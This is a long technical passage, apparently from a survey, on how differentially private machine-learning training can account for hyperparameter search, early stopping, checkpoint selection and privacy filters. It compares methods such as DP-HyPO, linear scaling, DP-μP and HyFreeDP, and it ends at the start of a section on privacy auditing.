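Ordinary hyperparameter search often uses earlier results to guide later ones, doing more runs near settings that did well. DP-HyPO, a 2023 framework by Hua Wang, Sheng Gao and colleagues, allows a limited form of this within private selection. The developer gives each setting a starting probability and may update the probabilities after every run, but each must stay between c and C times its starting value.

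Under these limits, the probability of drawing a given setting can differ between two neighbouring datasets by a factor of at most C/c, whatever the earlier results were. Each run therefore behaves like one with a privacy parameter of ε + ln(C/c), and at δ = 0 the privacy parameter of the whole search is (2 + η) times that. With ε = 0.5 and a logarithmic K, a search without adaptation has a privacy parameter of 1.0. This rises to 1.4 if probabilities may move by 10% in either direction, and to 3.8 if they may halve or double. A search that quickly concentrates on a few settings therefore has a weak privacy guarantee, and plain composition, which allows any amount of adaptation, may give a stronger one when the search is short.

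### Runs with different budgets

Private selection accounts for every run at the same ε, so including one run with little noise raises the ε of the whole search. Ghazi and colleagues remove this restriction with ex-post privacy, a guarantee whose ε depends on the output. If the released model comes from a run that is εᵢ-DP, the search has an ex-post ε of 2εᵢ + ε′, where ε′ is a small extra privacy budget. For example, if a search includes runs at ε = 4 and ε = 0.5 and releases the model from the second, its ex-post ε is 1 + ε′.

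The algorithm draws one secret number k from a geometric distribution. Each run on the list goes ahead with probability e^(−εᵢk), and the developer releases the best result among those that did. Because all runs share k, raising it by one can offset the effect that changing a record has on all the losing runs. The higher k is less likely by a factor of e^ε′, and it makes the winning run less likely to go ahead by a factor of e^εᵢ. Changing the record can also change the probability of the winner's output by a factor of e^εᵢ, so the exponents add up to 2εᵢ + ε′.

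The drawback is computing time. Suppose again that one run in ten gives a good model and the developer wants a 95% chance of releasing one, with εᵢ = 0.5. Ghazi and colleagues' theorem guarantees this if the list repeats each setting 1,476 times at ε′ = 0.5, or about 59,000 times at ε′ = 0.25. Fewer repetitions may be enough, but these numbers are far higher than anyone would use to train a network. The version for DP-SGD also adds a term that can grow with the length of the list.

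### Testing settings against a target

Sometimes a developer needs only settings that are good enough, not the best ones. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) studies this problem. The developer defines success, for example as 90% accuracy, and goes through a sequence of settings to find the first that succeeds in at least a share p* of its runs. For each setting, the algorithm draws the number of runs from a Poisson distribution with a noisy mean, counts the successes, and stops if the count passes a threshold.

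The total ε can be any positive number, even one smaller than the ε of a single run. The test as a whole satisfies DP with δ = 0 even if the trial runs are only (ε, δ)-DP. The developer may also change the target share during the search, which partly answers Papernot and Steinke's remark that adaptive searches need further analysis. But the test reveals only which setting passed, so training a model with that setting adds to the privacy loss.

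At a low ε, the test can only separate settings whose success rates differ greatly. Chaturvedi and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every method of this kind. For ten settings, runs at ε = 0.1, a total ε of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, no test can reliably separate success rates that differ by a factor of less than about 26. If the developer wants to accept settings that succeed half the time, the test may also accept one that succeeds 2% of the time. Their algorithm's guarantee is weaker than this limit, and needs a total ε of about 2 to separate success rates that differ by a factor of 20. "Near-optimal" in the title means that the upper and lower bounds have the same form but differ by constants in the exponents, which make a large difference at the scale of a real search.

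### Can the trial runs do without DP?

All the methods so far rely on DP trial runs. *Constant-overhead Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) claims that the trial runs don't need to be DP, and that the extra privacy loss from tuning depends neither on the number of settings nor on the ε of the final run.

Their method splits the training set into k separate parts. For each setting, the developer trains one model on each part, with or without DP, and averages the k validation accuracies. One training record affects only one of the k models, so it changes the average by at most 1/k. The developer then uses AboveThreshold to test whether any setting beats a target accuracy, adding noise to both the target and the averages. If one does, the target rises in growing steps; otherwise the steps shrink. When the step size reaches zero, the developer takes the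 last setting that passed and trains a final model on all the data with DP.

The basic idea is sound, because non-private models are harmless if they stay secret and influence the release only through a noisy, low-sensitivity score. Each round of questions uses a fixed amount ε₀ of the privacy budget, regardless of how many settings there are. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the accuracy range divided by the smallest step. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, the number was about three times that logarithm, or roughly 14 rounds for steps of one percentage point.

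But the number of rounds is random and depends on the data, so the total cost is not fixed in advance. Their proof bounds the number only with high probability and adds the chance of failure to δ. This added term is of order

$$n^{-g k\varepsilon_0/4}\,\ln n,$$

where g is the smallest step and n is the accuracy range divided by g. They suggest choosing k of at least 5/ε₀. With g = 0.01, n = 100 and k = 5/ε₀, the expression comes to 4.3 if the hidden constant is 1. A δ above 1 guarantees nothing. To bring it down to 10⁻⁵, k would have to be about 1,130/ε₀. At ε₀ = 0.1 that means some 11,300 parts, so the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits would leave about five images for each model.

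The developer can repair the proof by fixing a maximum number of rounds in advance. With a limit of 20 rounds, choosing the settings adds at most 20ε₀ to ε and nothing to δ. The proof covers only training records, but the same noise also protects validation records if there are at least k of them.

Even with this repair, the method is inaccurate. At k = 5/ε₀, the Laplace noise on each average accuracy has a scale of 80 percentage points, so the choice between settings is nearly random. Yet Ding and colleagues report that the selected setting came close to the best one at this value of k, which is hard to reconcile with that much noise. They tested the method only on simulated scores and trained no models. Reducing the noise scale to one percentage point requires k = 400/ε₀, or 4,000 parts at ε₀ = 0.1. A search over 100 settings would then require training 400,000 small models. The settings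 that suit a non-private model trained on a few records also may not suit a DP run on the whole dataset.

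## Stopping points, checkpoints and privacy levels chosen from results

The calculation of ε depends on the number of steps T but not on the learning rate, and ε grows roughly with the square root of T. If a developer picks T by watching the run, the choice may reveal something about the data, and it is unclear which T to use in the calculation.

Stopping at the right time matters a lot in DP training because later steps can add more noise than progress. In an experiment at ε = 0.8 in *How Private is Your Attention?* (2025), the test error fell for about 140 steps and then rose. The best length is also hard to guess. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) train boosted decision trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and so acts as a training step. At high ε, the best number of trees was 60 on one dataset and 6,000 on another. At low ε, the best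 number on the second dataset was 600.

### Stopping at step 4,000 of 10,000

The earlier example has σ = 4, 10,000 planned steps and ε ≈ 1.26. Suppose the developer stops at step 4,000 because the length of the noisy gradients has levelled off. With T = 4,000, the RDP bound is 0.013λ and ε is about 0.79.

The developer should still publish 1.26. If training had continued to step 10,000 and the developer had discarded everything after step 4,000, the released model would be the same. That model is a function of the full run's noisy gradients, so the full run's guarantee covers it by post-processing. No such argument supports 0.79. On a neighbouring dataset, or on the same dataset with different noise, the curve might have flattened at step 9,000 or not at all. A guarantee given in advance has to cover all these outcomes, so it depends on the planned maximum number of steps.

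*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) gives an extreme example of the same problem. A procedure publishes the entire dataset with probability ½ and otherwise publishes nothing. Nobody loses any privacy when it publishes nothing, but the procedure still doesn't have ε = 0.

If a procedure has no planned maximum length, it may be impossible to state an ε in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that keeps querying the data until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold. No useful ε can be given for this program beforehand because it could run for an arbitrarily long time.

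### What the stopping rule may look at

The argument for 1.26 requires that the decision to stop use only outputs that the accountant already covers, and the rule in *MammothDP* meets this condition. For a regression with squared error, each record's gradient is its prediction error, so the sum of the gradients shows whether the model predicts too high or too low overall. Training already releases noisy versions of these sums. The rule records their sign early in training and stops once later sums have swung the other way by more than a threshold. This threshold is three times the noise in one tree's sum, multiplied by 10^ε so that training continues longer when there is less noise.

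This uses no extra privacy budget. It gave better models than a fixed number of trees on both regression datasets. On classification data, which the theory behind the rule does not cover, it helped only at low ε.

Stopping on a score from public validation data also adds no privacy loss for the training records. If the validation data is private, the scores need noise. Suppose the developer scores the model every 1,000 steps on 1,000 private records held out from training. If the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 12.4 correct answers to each of the ten scores, their total RDP privacy loss equals that of the 10,000 training steps. Räisä and colleagues prove that for stopping rules, as with held-out scores in a hyperparameter search, the overall loss is the larger of the two, not their sum. The ε therefore stays at 1.26, provided the split doesn't depend on the data. However,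 12.4 answers are 1.2 percentage points, and a flattening curve may change by less than that between checks. With 10,000 validation records the noise falls to 0.12 points, but the developer can't train on those records.

The exact training loss is the most convenient signal for deciding when to stop, but using it breaks the privacy guarantee. Suppose training stops when the total loss first falls below 500, each step near that point lowers it by less than 0.5, and Alice's record has a loss of about 1.5. Without Alice, the other records' total loss ends between 499.5 and 500. With her, training continues until their total is below 498.5. An observer who knows the other records can compute their total loss under the released model and tell whether hers was included. Adding more noise to the gradients doesn't help, because the rule uses the exact loss of the model that the noisy updates produced.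 The developer can fix this by capping each record's loss, adding noise to the total and including the checks in the privacy accounting.

### Choosing a checkpoint afterwards

A developer can also let the run finish, save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and decide later which one to release. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints from one run need not add to the privacy loss, as choosing the best of ten separate runs does. The run's ε of 1.26 already covers the release of every noisy gradient, and therefore of all ten checkpoints. Choosing with public data is post-processing, so the same ε still holds. If the choice depends on scores computed from private records, those scores need noise and a privacy budget, as they do in a hyperparameter search.

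| What the developer does | ε for the training records |
|---|---|
| Trains for 10,000 steps and releases the checkpoint at 4,000, as decided beforehand | 0.79 |
| Compares all checkpoints on public data and releases the one at 4,000 | 1.26 |
| Tosses a coin between the checkpoints at 4,000 and 10,000 | 1.22 |
| Releases the average of those two checkpoints | 1.26 |
| Releases the checkpoint with the lowest exact training loss | No general bound |

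In the second row, the later checkpoints influence the release even though the developer discards them. If one of them had scored better, the developer would have released it instead.

The figure for the coin toss comes from a formula in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, where Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) study ways to combine models trained on the same data. If the developer releases checkpoint i with a fixed probability πᵢ, and that checkpoint has RDP cost rᵢ(λ), the cost of the release is at most

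$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\sum_i \pi_i\,e^{(\lambda-1)\,r_i(\lambda)}.$$

The checkpoint with the weakest guarantee dominates this sum. Even if the developer has only a 10% chance of releasing the checkpoint at 10,000, ε is 1.13. The bound also holds if the developer says which checkpoint the toss selected, but not if they toss again because they dislike the result.

Averaging checkpoints can improve accuracy, because it smooths out some of the noise from training. Yin and colleagues explain why it doesn't lower the stated ε. Let θ₁ be the earlier checkpoint and θ₂ the later one. Their weighted average is

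$$w\theta_1+(1-w)\theta_2=\theta_1+(1-w)(\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

The average is the model that results from multiplying every update between the two checkpoints by 1 − w. The accountant's ε doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it is the same for the average as for θ₂. The average may still leak less than θ₂, because an observer who sees only the average can't separate the early noise from the late noise. A different proof might use this to give a lower ε.

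### Filters and odometers

If a developer plans 10,000 training steps but stops at step 4,000, the privacy budget for the remaining 6,000 is unused. A privacy filter lets the developer use it for other computations. The developer sets a total budget before first using the data, and the filter adds up the privacy loss from each computation and halts before the total exceeds the budget. Later computations, and the privacy loss from each, may depend on earlier results.

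For an RDP filter, the developer must also fix the order λ in advance. At λ = 20, the budget for the 10,000 planned steps is 0.652. The first 4,000 use 0.261, which leaves 0.391. The developer could use this for 6,000 more steps, or for a count of patients with some condition, with added noise of standard deviation 5.1. Either way, the model and the later analysis together have ε ≈ 1.26.

Kirschte and colleagues intend their early stopping for use with such a filter. In their plots of accuracy against ε, they report only the budget that training used. This is sensible for showing how much budget remains for other studies, but it makes the results look better than those of a method whose ε is guaranteed in advance.

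An odometer also keeps a running total, but the developer doesn't have to set a budget. Rogers and colleagues prove that a developer can build one by adding the ε's of the steps that actually happened. They also prove that the same approach can fail with the tighter composition theorem, in which the total grows with the square root of the number of steps.

We can think of the privacy loss as evidence for or against the presence of Alice's record. Each noisy step pushes the evidence a little one way or the other, like a random walk. After a number of steps k fixed in advance, the evidence will rarely have moved further than some multiple of √k. But someone who watches the walk and decides when to stop can wait until it has moved unusually far. Given enough time, the distance will exceed any fixed multiple of √k, where k is now the number of steps taken so far.

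An odometer's bound must hold at every moment, so it has to be larger. Rogers and colleagues construct one that is larger by a factor of at most about √(ln ln n) for n records, which is 1.6 for a million records. They prove that an increase of this kind is unavoidable. A filter only has to keep the loss below one fixed limit, so it can match the tighter theorem up to constant factors.

An odometer's reading is easy to confuse with an ordinary guarantee, which is fixed in advance. According to Räisä and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Lécuyer describes its odometer as providing (ε, δ)-DP. They show that this is false if it means a guarantee in advance, because a valid odometer can report ε = 0 in their example with the coin toss over the whole dataset.

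All these methods count each step at its worst-case privacy loss, even if the actual output revealed very little. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, instead track the privacy loss of the actual outputs, which can allow more releases. Checking only that the next step has at most a probability δ of exceeding the budget is not enough, because the risk accumulates over steps. Suppose each step reveals the data with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing. Harmless results use none of the budget, so the process continues until the data is revealed. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the chance of this within 100,000 steps is 63%.

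The repaired filter of Taylor and colleagues sets a maximum number of steps and splits δ among them. It also decides whether to allow step i + 1 before using the output of step i, so the stopping time doesn't depend on the latest output. But it has to track the privacy loss for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, which seems infeasible for a neural network.

### Raising ε until the model is good enough

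Developers often know what accuracy they need but not what ε will achieve it. They can start with a small ε and double it until a model is accurate enough. If ε = 0.51 would have been enough, they might train at 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, for a total ε of 1.875. Ghazi and colleagues note that the total can be up to four times the smallest sufficient ε, because the failed attempts count toward it and the last attempt may overshoot.

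In 2017, Ligett and colleagues found a way to incur only the privacy loss of the last attempt. In their "accuracy first" approach, the developer sets the accuracy and finds the smallest ε that reaches it. Their method releases a quantity with a lot of Laplace noise and then removes the noise in stages. In 2022, Whitehouse and colleagues did the same for Gaussian noise with their Brownian mechanism.

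Räisä and colleagues give an equivalent version that is easier to follow. Suppose a developer releases a quantity of sensitivity 1 with noise of standard deviation 10, for an RDP privacy loss of λ/200. If the result isn't accurate enough, the developer makes a second, independent release with noise of standard deviation 5.77, which adds a loss of 3λ/200. Averaging the two releases, with a quarter of the weight on the first, gives a result with noise of standard deviation 5. The total loss is λ/50, the same as for a single release with that much noise, so the failed attempt adds no privacy loss.

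This works for a quantity that the developer can compute once and then add noise to, such as a table of counts. DP-SGD adds noise throughout training, so the developer can't remove it afterward. But continuing the same run can have a similar effect. Extending a run from 4,000 steps to 10,000 gives the same total privacy loss as training for 10,000 steps from the start. For separate runs, the developer can instead use the ex-post search of Ghazi and colleagues, which has about twice the ε of the winning run.

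Räisä and colleagues tested continued training on the last layer of an image classifier, using 500 CIFAR-10 images. They started at ε = 1.5 and trained for longer whenever validation accuracy was below the target. The method reached the target with both public and private validation data. But they had chosen the other hyperparameters in 20 trial runs, and the reported ε does not account for those runs.

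They also used the Brownian mechanism to generate synthetic census records at seven privacy levels, from ε = 0.62 to ε = 1.61. After each release, they trained a classifier on the synthetic records and checked its accuracy on private validation data. The target was 82.5%, and synthetic data generated without noise reached 82.9%. The noise in each check had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, about as large as the gap between those figures, so it is unsurprising that only 60% of the accepted results truly met the target. Replacing the separate noisy scores with a version of AboveThreshold lowered the average ε, but only 40% of the accepted results met the target.

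### What an ex-post ε promises

When ε depends on the result, the guarantee is ex-post. The developer reports a value ε(o) with each output o, and the probability of o may differ between neighbouring datasets by a factor of at most e^ε(o). After the model is released, a person in the data can read ε(o) much like an ordinary ε, as a limit on how far the model has shifted an observer's odds that their record was used.

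An ex-post guarantee alone doesn't ensure that the reported ε is small. A procedure that publishes the whole dataset half the time satisfies the guarantee, as long as it reports ε = ∞ whenever it publishes. An upper limit on the reported ε solves this, because the limit is then an ordinary privacy guarantee that holds in advance.

Whitehouse and colleagues allow a small failure probability δ, requiring that the privacy loss exceed the reported ε with probability at most δ. Räisä and colleagues prove that a guarantee defined this way can stop holding after post-processing. For example, suppose the reported ε lets an output's probability differ between neighbouring datasets by at most a factor of 2, and δ is 1%. Output A has probability 1% on one dataset and 0% on its neighbour, and output B has 40% and 20%. Only A breaks the limit, and it occurs at most 1% of the time, so the definition holds.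 Merging A and B into a single output gives probabilities of 41% and 20%, a ratio of 2.05, so an output that breaks the limit now occurs 41% of the time on the first dataset.

To avoid this, Räisä and colleagues use an ex-post form of RDP, which Ghazi and colleagues proposed independently. It treats the reported ε as part of the output and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,\varepsilon)\sim M(D')}\!\left[e^{(1-\lambda)\varepsilon}\left(\frac{p_D(y,\varepsilon)}{p_{D'}(y,\varepsilon)}\right)^{\lambda}\right]\le 1,$$

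where p_D and p_D′ are the probability densities of the output on the two datasets. If ε is constant, this is ordinary RDP. The definition does survive post-processing, and it covers what the reported ε itself reveals, such as how long training lasted.

Under this definition, the run that stopped at step 4,000 has an ex-post ε of 0.87 if the developer fixed λ = 20 in advance. The figure of 0.79 doesn't quite meet the definition because it uses the order that gives the smallest ε for 4,000 steps, about λ = 31, which the developer could only know after stopping. In the image experiment, Räisä and colleagues take the best order for whichever stopping point occurred. They argue that this is valid because the bound holds at every order. But each order's bound may fail with probability δ, and different stopping points can use different orders, so with ten possible stopping points their argument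 shows only that the total failure probability is at most 10δ. The developer can correct for this by using δ/10 in each conversion, which gives an ε of 0.86 in the 4,000-step example.

Räisä and colleagues recommend that developers report the ex-post value together with how they computed it. When a patient is deciding whether to let a hospital train on their record, nobody knows the ex-post value of 0.87 yet, so the consent form has to give 1.26.

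## Reducing or avoiding the search on private data

A developer can reduce the privacy loss from a hyperparameter search by running the trials on other data, adding more noise to each trial, or replacing the search with a rule that sets the values within a single run.

### Tuning on public data

Suppose a hospital tunes a classifier on a public collection of X-rays and then trains it once, with DP, on the hospital's own X-rays. The settings depend only on the public collection, so they are the same whether or not any one patient's X-ray is in the hospital's data. They therefore count as constants in the privacy proof, and the ε of the one private run covers the whole procedure, however long the public search was.

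Tuning on public data no longer avoids extra privacy loss if the developer picks the public dataset by comparing it with the private records, or chooses new settings after a disappointing private run. In the second case, the first private run becomes a trial, and its privacy loss counts too.

The public trials should include clipping and noise, even though public data doesn't need the privacy protection, because DP training often needs different settings. In *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, Bu and Liu (2025) fine-tuned an image model to recognise traffic signs. Gradually lowering the learning rate, a standard practice, reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 90.3% without DP and from 86.2% to 48.6% at ε = 1. A small public dataset needs more noise than a large private one to reach the same ε, so it is better to copy the private run's noise multiplier, batch size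 and number of steps than its ε.

Differences in the data are harder to correct for. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization*, tried to choose learning rates for ImageNet, a large image collection, using half of its images. Two rates that performed very differently on the full dataset both led to overfitting on the half. They tried several remedies, but none made results on the half consistently predict results on the full dataset. A different dataset could easily be a worse guide. The choice of architecture carried over much better. Of the pretrained models they compared, the one with the best non-private ImageNet accuracy was also the best on all five private tasks.

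Researchers disagree about whether data from the web counts as public. In a 2022 paper, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini question whether training on large web-scraped datasets should be called privacy-preserving, since people may not have meant their data for this use. They also doubt that common benchmarks show how well such models work on sensitive data, which may look nothing like web data. Panda and colleagues partly answer the second point. Starting from models pretrained on ImageNet, they reached 93.9% at ε = 1 on images of tissue samples. They reached only 45.4% on satellite images, but report that non-private training did not do much better.

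The first point is about consent, so accuracy figures can't settle it. It is a more serious concern for pretraining, which uses web data to set millions of weights, than for tuning, which uses data to choose a few numbers. In either case, the hospital's ε doesn't protect the people in the public collection. If Alice's X-ray is in both datasets, ε covers only the hospital's copy.

### Extrapolating from noisy trial runs

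Panda and colleagues search for hyperparameters on the private data itself, but with so much noise that the trials add little to the total privacy loss. They then extrapolate from the results to set the hyperparameters for the final run, which has less noise.

To keep the search small, they combine the learning rate η and the number of steps T into one number, r = η × T, and fix everything else, including a clipping bound of 1 and batches that contain the whole dataset. For a simplified, convex problem, they bound how far noise can push the weights from where noiseless training would have taken them. After some simplification the bound grows with ηT. A run at a higher ε has less noise and can afford a larger r, and their rule assumes that the best r rises along a straight line. The procedure has three steps:

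1. Train three models at a small ε, such as 0.1, each with a random r, and keep the best r. Do the same at a second small value, such as 0.2.
2. Draw a line through the two points and read off r at the ε of the final run.
3. Pick any η and T with that product, and train the final model.

On a dataset of question pairs, the best values of r were 11.7 at ε = 0.1 and 17.55 at ε = 0.2. The line through these two points, r = 5.85 + 58.5ε, gives r = 64.35 at ε = 1, which is the value reported for the final run. The reported total ε is 1.2.

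The accounting uses Gaussian DP. With n trials at each of two levels,

$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{n\mu_1^2+n\mu_2^2+\mu_f^2},$$

where μ_f belongs to the final run. For a total of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, three trials at ε = 0.1 and three at 0.2 leave ε = 0.88 for the final run. The six trials use about a fifth of the squared total. With this split, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.81%, compared with 99.00% for a run that had the whole budget and whose tuning was not counted.

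The formula covers the trial models but not their training-set scores, which the published algorithm uses to pick the best run. As in other private searches, these scores need noise, but the effect is small. With 50,000 records, adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each count of correct answers changes the measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and the six noisy scores add less than 1% to the squared total.

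Panda and colleagues compared their method with a single run at random settings and with a grid search whose privacy loss they did not count:

| Task | Random settings | Linear scaling | Uncounted grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no public data | 44.0 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet | 81.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 49.3 | 78.1 | 82.4 |

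On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, linear scaling reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66% for Papernot and Steinke's private selection method and 67% for Koskela and Kulkarni's variant. Some of the gap probably arises because linear scaling can use a tighter privacy accountant, which the private selection theorems don't support. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.1, the tighter accountant alone raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

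The method fails when the total ε is small and the task is hard. On ImageNet below about ε = 0.5, trials that leave enough of the privacy budget for a useful final run are too noisy to show which r is better. The method also works less well when it tunes more settings. When Panda and colleagues included batch size and clipping bound in the product, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 89.1% to 87.9%.

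### Transferring settings from a smaller model

For large models, the computing time of a search can matter as much as its privacy loss. Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate with the layer's width, so that the best learning rate for a narrow network is also about right for a wide one. A developer can then tune a small proxy model and train the large model once.

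*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) explains why the μP rules fail under DP. A layer's weights form a matrix, and μP scales an update according to how much it can stretch the vectors that pass through the layer. One example's gradient acts in a single direction, so clipping limits its stretch whatever the width. Noise acts in all directions, and its stretch grows like √n + √m for a layer with n inputs and m outputs. In a wide network the noise dominates, and scaling the whole update down to the size μP requires makes the gradient's contribution vanish.

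Their version, DP-μP, therefore also keeps the ratio of noise to signal equal in each layer of the two models, which requires training the narrow proxy with more noise. In their worked example, the target has hidden layers 8,192 units wide and a noise multiplier of about 1, and the proxy's hidden layers are 128 units wide. The ratio of √n + √m between the two models is 8 for the hidden layers, 6.5 for the output layer and 2.2 for the input layer, whose number of inputs is fixed. The proxy's noise multiplier is the root mean square of these ratios over its five layers, which is 6.9. Separate clipping bounds for the target's layers compensate for the remaining differences.

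Wang and colleagues account for the whole procedure in parts:

- Working out the proxy's noise and the target's clipping bounds uses only the architectures and privacy parameters, so it costs nothing.
- The search has its own guarantee, ε_search, which must cover every proxy run on the private data and the choice among them. It is zero if the search uses public data.
- Converting the proxy's learning rate into the target's is post-processing.
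- Training the target costs ε_train.

By composition, the total privacy loss is at most ε_search + ε_train. Transfer between models adds no privacy loss, but a search over private proxy runs does. The ε = 2 reported in the experiments covers only the target model.

Wang and colleagues write that the search adds little privacy loss, but they give no figure. This holds in the worked example. The target trains for 1,000 steps at a sampling rate of 1%, with ε = 2. Ten proxy runs of the same length at a noise multiplier of 6.9 together have ε ≈ 0.6. Adding the two gives 2.6, and composing all the runs in RDP gives about 2.1. The scores also need some noise. The increase is small because the target is 64 times as wide as the proxy. If the proxy were a quarter as wide as the target, its noise multiplier would be at most twice the target's, and ten runs would raise ε from 2 to about 3.

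On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for an ordinary network trained with DP-SGD fell by a factor of 5.7 as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. With DP-μP, it changed by a factor of only 1.6. At the largest width, DP-μP reached 41.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for an ordinary network tuned at that width. Both scores are low for CIFAR-10, so the test is better evidence that the best learning rate stays stable than that the method produces useful models. In a language experiment, learning rates ranked in the same order on a proxy with 76 million parameters as on the target with 788 million, and each proxy run needed about a tenth of the computation. The method covers changes in width and batch size but not in the number of layers.

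### Setting the learning rate during training

Bu and Liu's method, HyFreeDP, avoids trial runs. It uses automatic clipping, so the learning rate is the main setting left to tune, and it adjusts that rate during training.

Every few steps, it measures the average loss at three points: at the current weights (L₀), one step forward along the noisy update (L_f) and one step backward (L_b). It caps each example's loss before averaging and adds noise to each average. Then it fits a parabola through the three noisy values and moves the learning rate to the parabola's lowest point:

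$$\eta_{\text{new}}=\eta\cdot\frac{L_b-L_f}{2\,(L_f+L_b-2L_0)}.$$

If the loss is 2.00 at the current weights, 1.92 after a step forward and 2.12 after a step backward, the new learning rate is 2.5 times the old one. The cap comes from earlier noisy losses, so both the learning rate and the cap are functions of earlier DP outputs, as the proof requires.

A loss is a single number, so protecting it takes far less of the privacy budget than protecting a gradient with millions of coordinates. Bu and Liu reserve about 1% of the budget for the losses, which adds about 1% to the gradient noise. If the gradient noise multiplier is about 1 and the learning rate is updated every five steps, each loss needs a noise multiplier of about 3.4 under their Gaussian DP formula.

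That can still be too much noise for small batches. With 1,000 examples and a cap of 6, each noisy loss is off by about 0.02. The bracketed sum in the formula is then off by about 0.05, which is more than its true value of 0.04 in the example above. With 10,000 examples, the error in the sum falls to 0.005. Bu and Liu report that the noise barely affected the fitted curves in their test on CIFAR-100.

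Their formula also slightly understates the run's Gaussian DP parameter. It treats the gradient and the three losses as if each came from its own random batch, but the algorithm computes all four from the same batch, so Alice's record is in all of them or in none. Accounting for the shared batch raises the parameter by about 3% for the values above, which a little more noise would offset.

Bu and Liu compared HyFreeDP with the best of five constant learning rates, chosen without counting the privacy loss from the search. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a small image model at ε = 1, HyFreeDP's accuracy ranged from 2.4 points lower (68.0% against 70.4%, on photos of food) to 7.7 points higher (74.7% against 67.0%, on traffic signs). The gains are possible because a rate that changes during training can beat any constant one, and a better constant rate may lie between the five tested.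 For GPT-2, a small language model, the two methods scored nearly the same. Prodigy, an automatic method designed for ordinary training, reached 27.5% on CIFAR-10 with the same image setup, where HyFreeDP reached 96.4%.

The comparison with private selection is less convincing. Bu and Liu simulated it by giving 85% of the budget to a final run with a learning rate from an earlier search. At ε = 3 this run scored 42.0% on traffic signs, but the best constant learning rate had scored 67.0% at ε = 1. Losing 15% of the budget can't explain the lower score, so the simulated method probably had a poor learning rate.

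HyFreeDP does not choose the batch size or the number of steps, which Bu and Liu treat as robust enough to fix in advance. Mohapatra and colleagues designed an optimiser that sets its learning rate without looking at the data, but when Panda and colleagues tried their own implementation of it on ImageNet, they still had to tune the number of passes. Their implementation reached 79% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 87% for linear scaling, even though they didn't count that tuning towards ε.

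### Fixing the settings in advance

Kirschte and colleagues want an ε of 0.1 or less, and they think private selection would raise it too much, by a factor of two or three. In MammothDP, they fix 15 hyperparameters of their boosted trees for all datasets and privacy levels. Only the number of trees adapts, through the stopping rule based on noisy gradients.

The number of trees is a sensible hyperparameter to tune while keeping the others fixed, because training more trees can make up for other poor choices, such as trees that are too shallow or that each see too few records. In tests, the fixed values performed nearly as well as fully tuned ones when the number of trees was well chosen.

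The fixed values are a compromise between the best settings on three datasets, so they depend on those datasets. Kirschte and colleagues therefore added two datasets that had not been used to choose the values, and early stopping showed the same pattern of gains on them. They compared the method with full, leaky tuning only on the original three datasets, where its accuracy was lower but comparable. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy the fixed values lose on new data.

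### Comparing the costs

| Method | Runs on the private data | Extra privacy cost | Computation | Accuracy compared with uncounted tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy data | 1 | None for the private records | A full search on public data | Depends on the proxy |
| Linear scaling | 7 | Final run gets 0.88 of a total ε of 1 | 7 runs | 0.2 to 5.4 points lower |
| DP-μP, private search | 1 large, plus 1 small per candidate | ε from 2 to 2.1 or 3 for ten candidates, depending on width | About a tenth of a full run per candidate (language test) | About equal in one test |
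| HyFreeDP | 1 | About 1% more gradient noise | 1.04 to 1.22 times one run, adjusting every five steps | 2.4 points lower to 7.7 higher |
| MammothDP | 1 | None | At most 1 run | Lower but comparable, on the datasets behind the fixed values |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks and privacy levels, so they can't be used to rank the methods. If privacy budget is the only concern, public data is the first option to try when a good proxy exists. When there is no good proxy and batches are large, an automatic learning rate is attractive. Linear scaling uses more of the budget but also selects the number of steps, which HyFreeDP sets by convention.

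Developers can also combine these methods. For example, they can run a DP-μP search on public data, which adds no privacy loss for the private records. Panda and colleagues suggest using their rule to choose the number of passes for an optimiser that sets its own learning rate.

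## How much tuning leaks when it is attacked

A privacy accountant gives a proven upper bound on ε, and a privacy audit gives a lower bound by attacking the training procedure. When the two bounds are close, a better proof can reduce the upper bound only slightly. When the lower bound exceeds the ε that the developer published, the published ε is wrong.

### From an attacker's errors to a lower bound

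The auditor picks a dataset and one extra record, say Alice's, and runs the whole procedure many times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include her. An attacker looks at each result and guesses. Let FP be the share of runs without Alice in which the attacker wrongly guesses that she was included, and FN the share of runs with her in which the attacker misses her. The guess "Alice was included" then has probability 1 − FN with her record and FP without it, so DP requires 1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP + δ. Rearranging this, and doing the same for the opposite guess, gives

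$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FP}}{\mathrm{FN}}\right\}.$$

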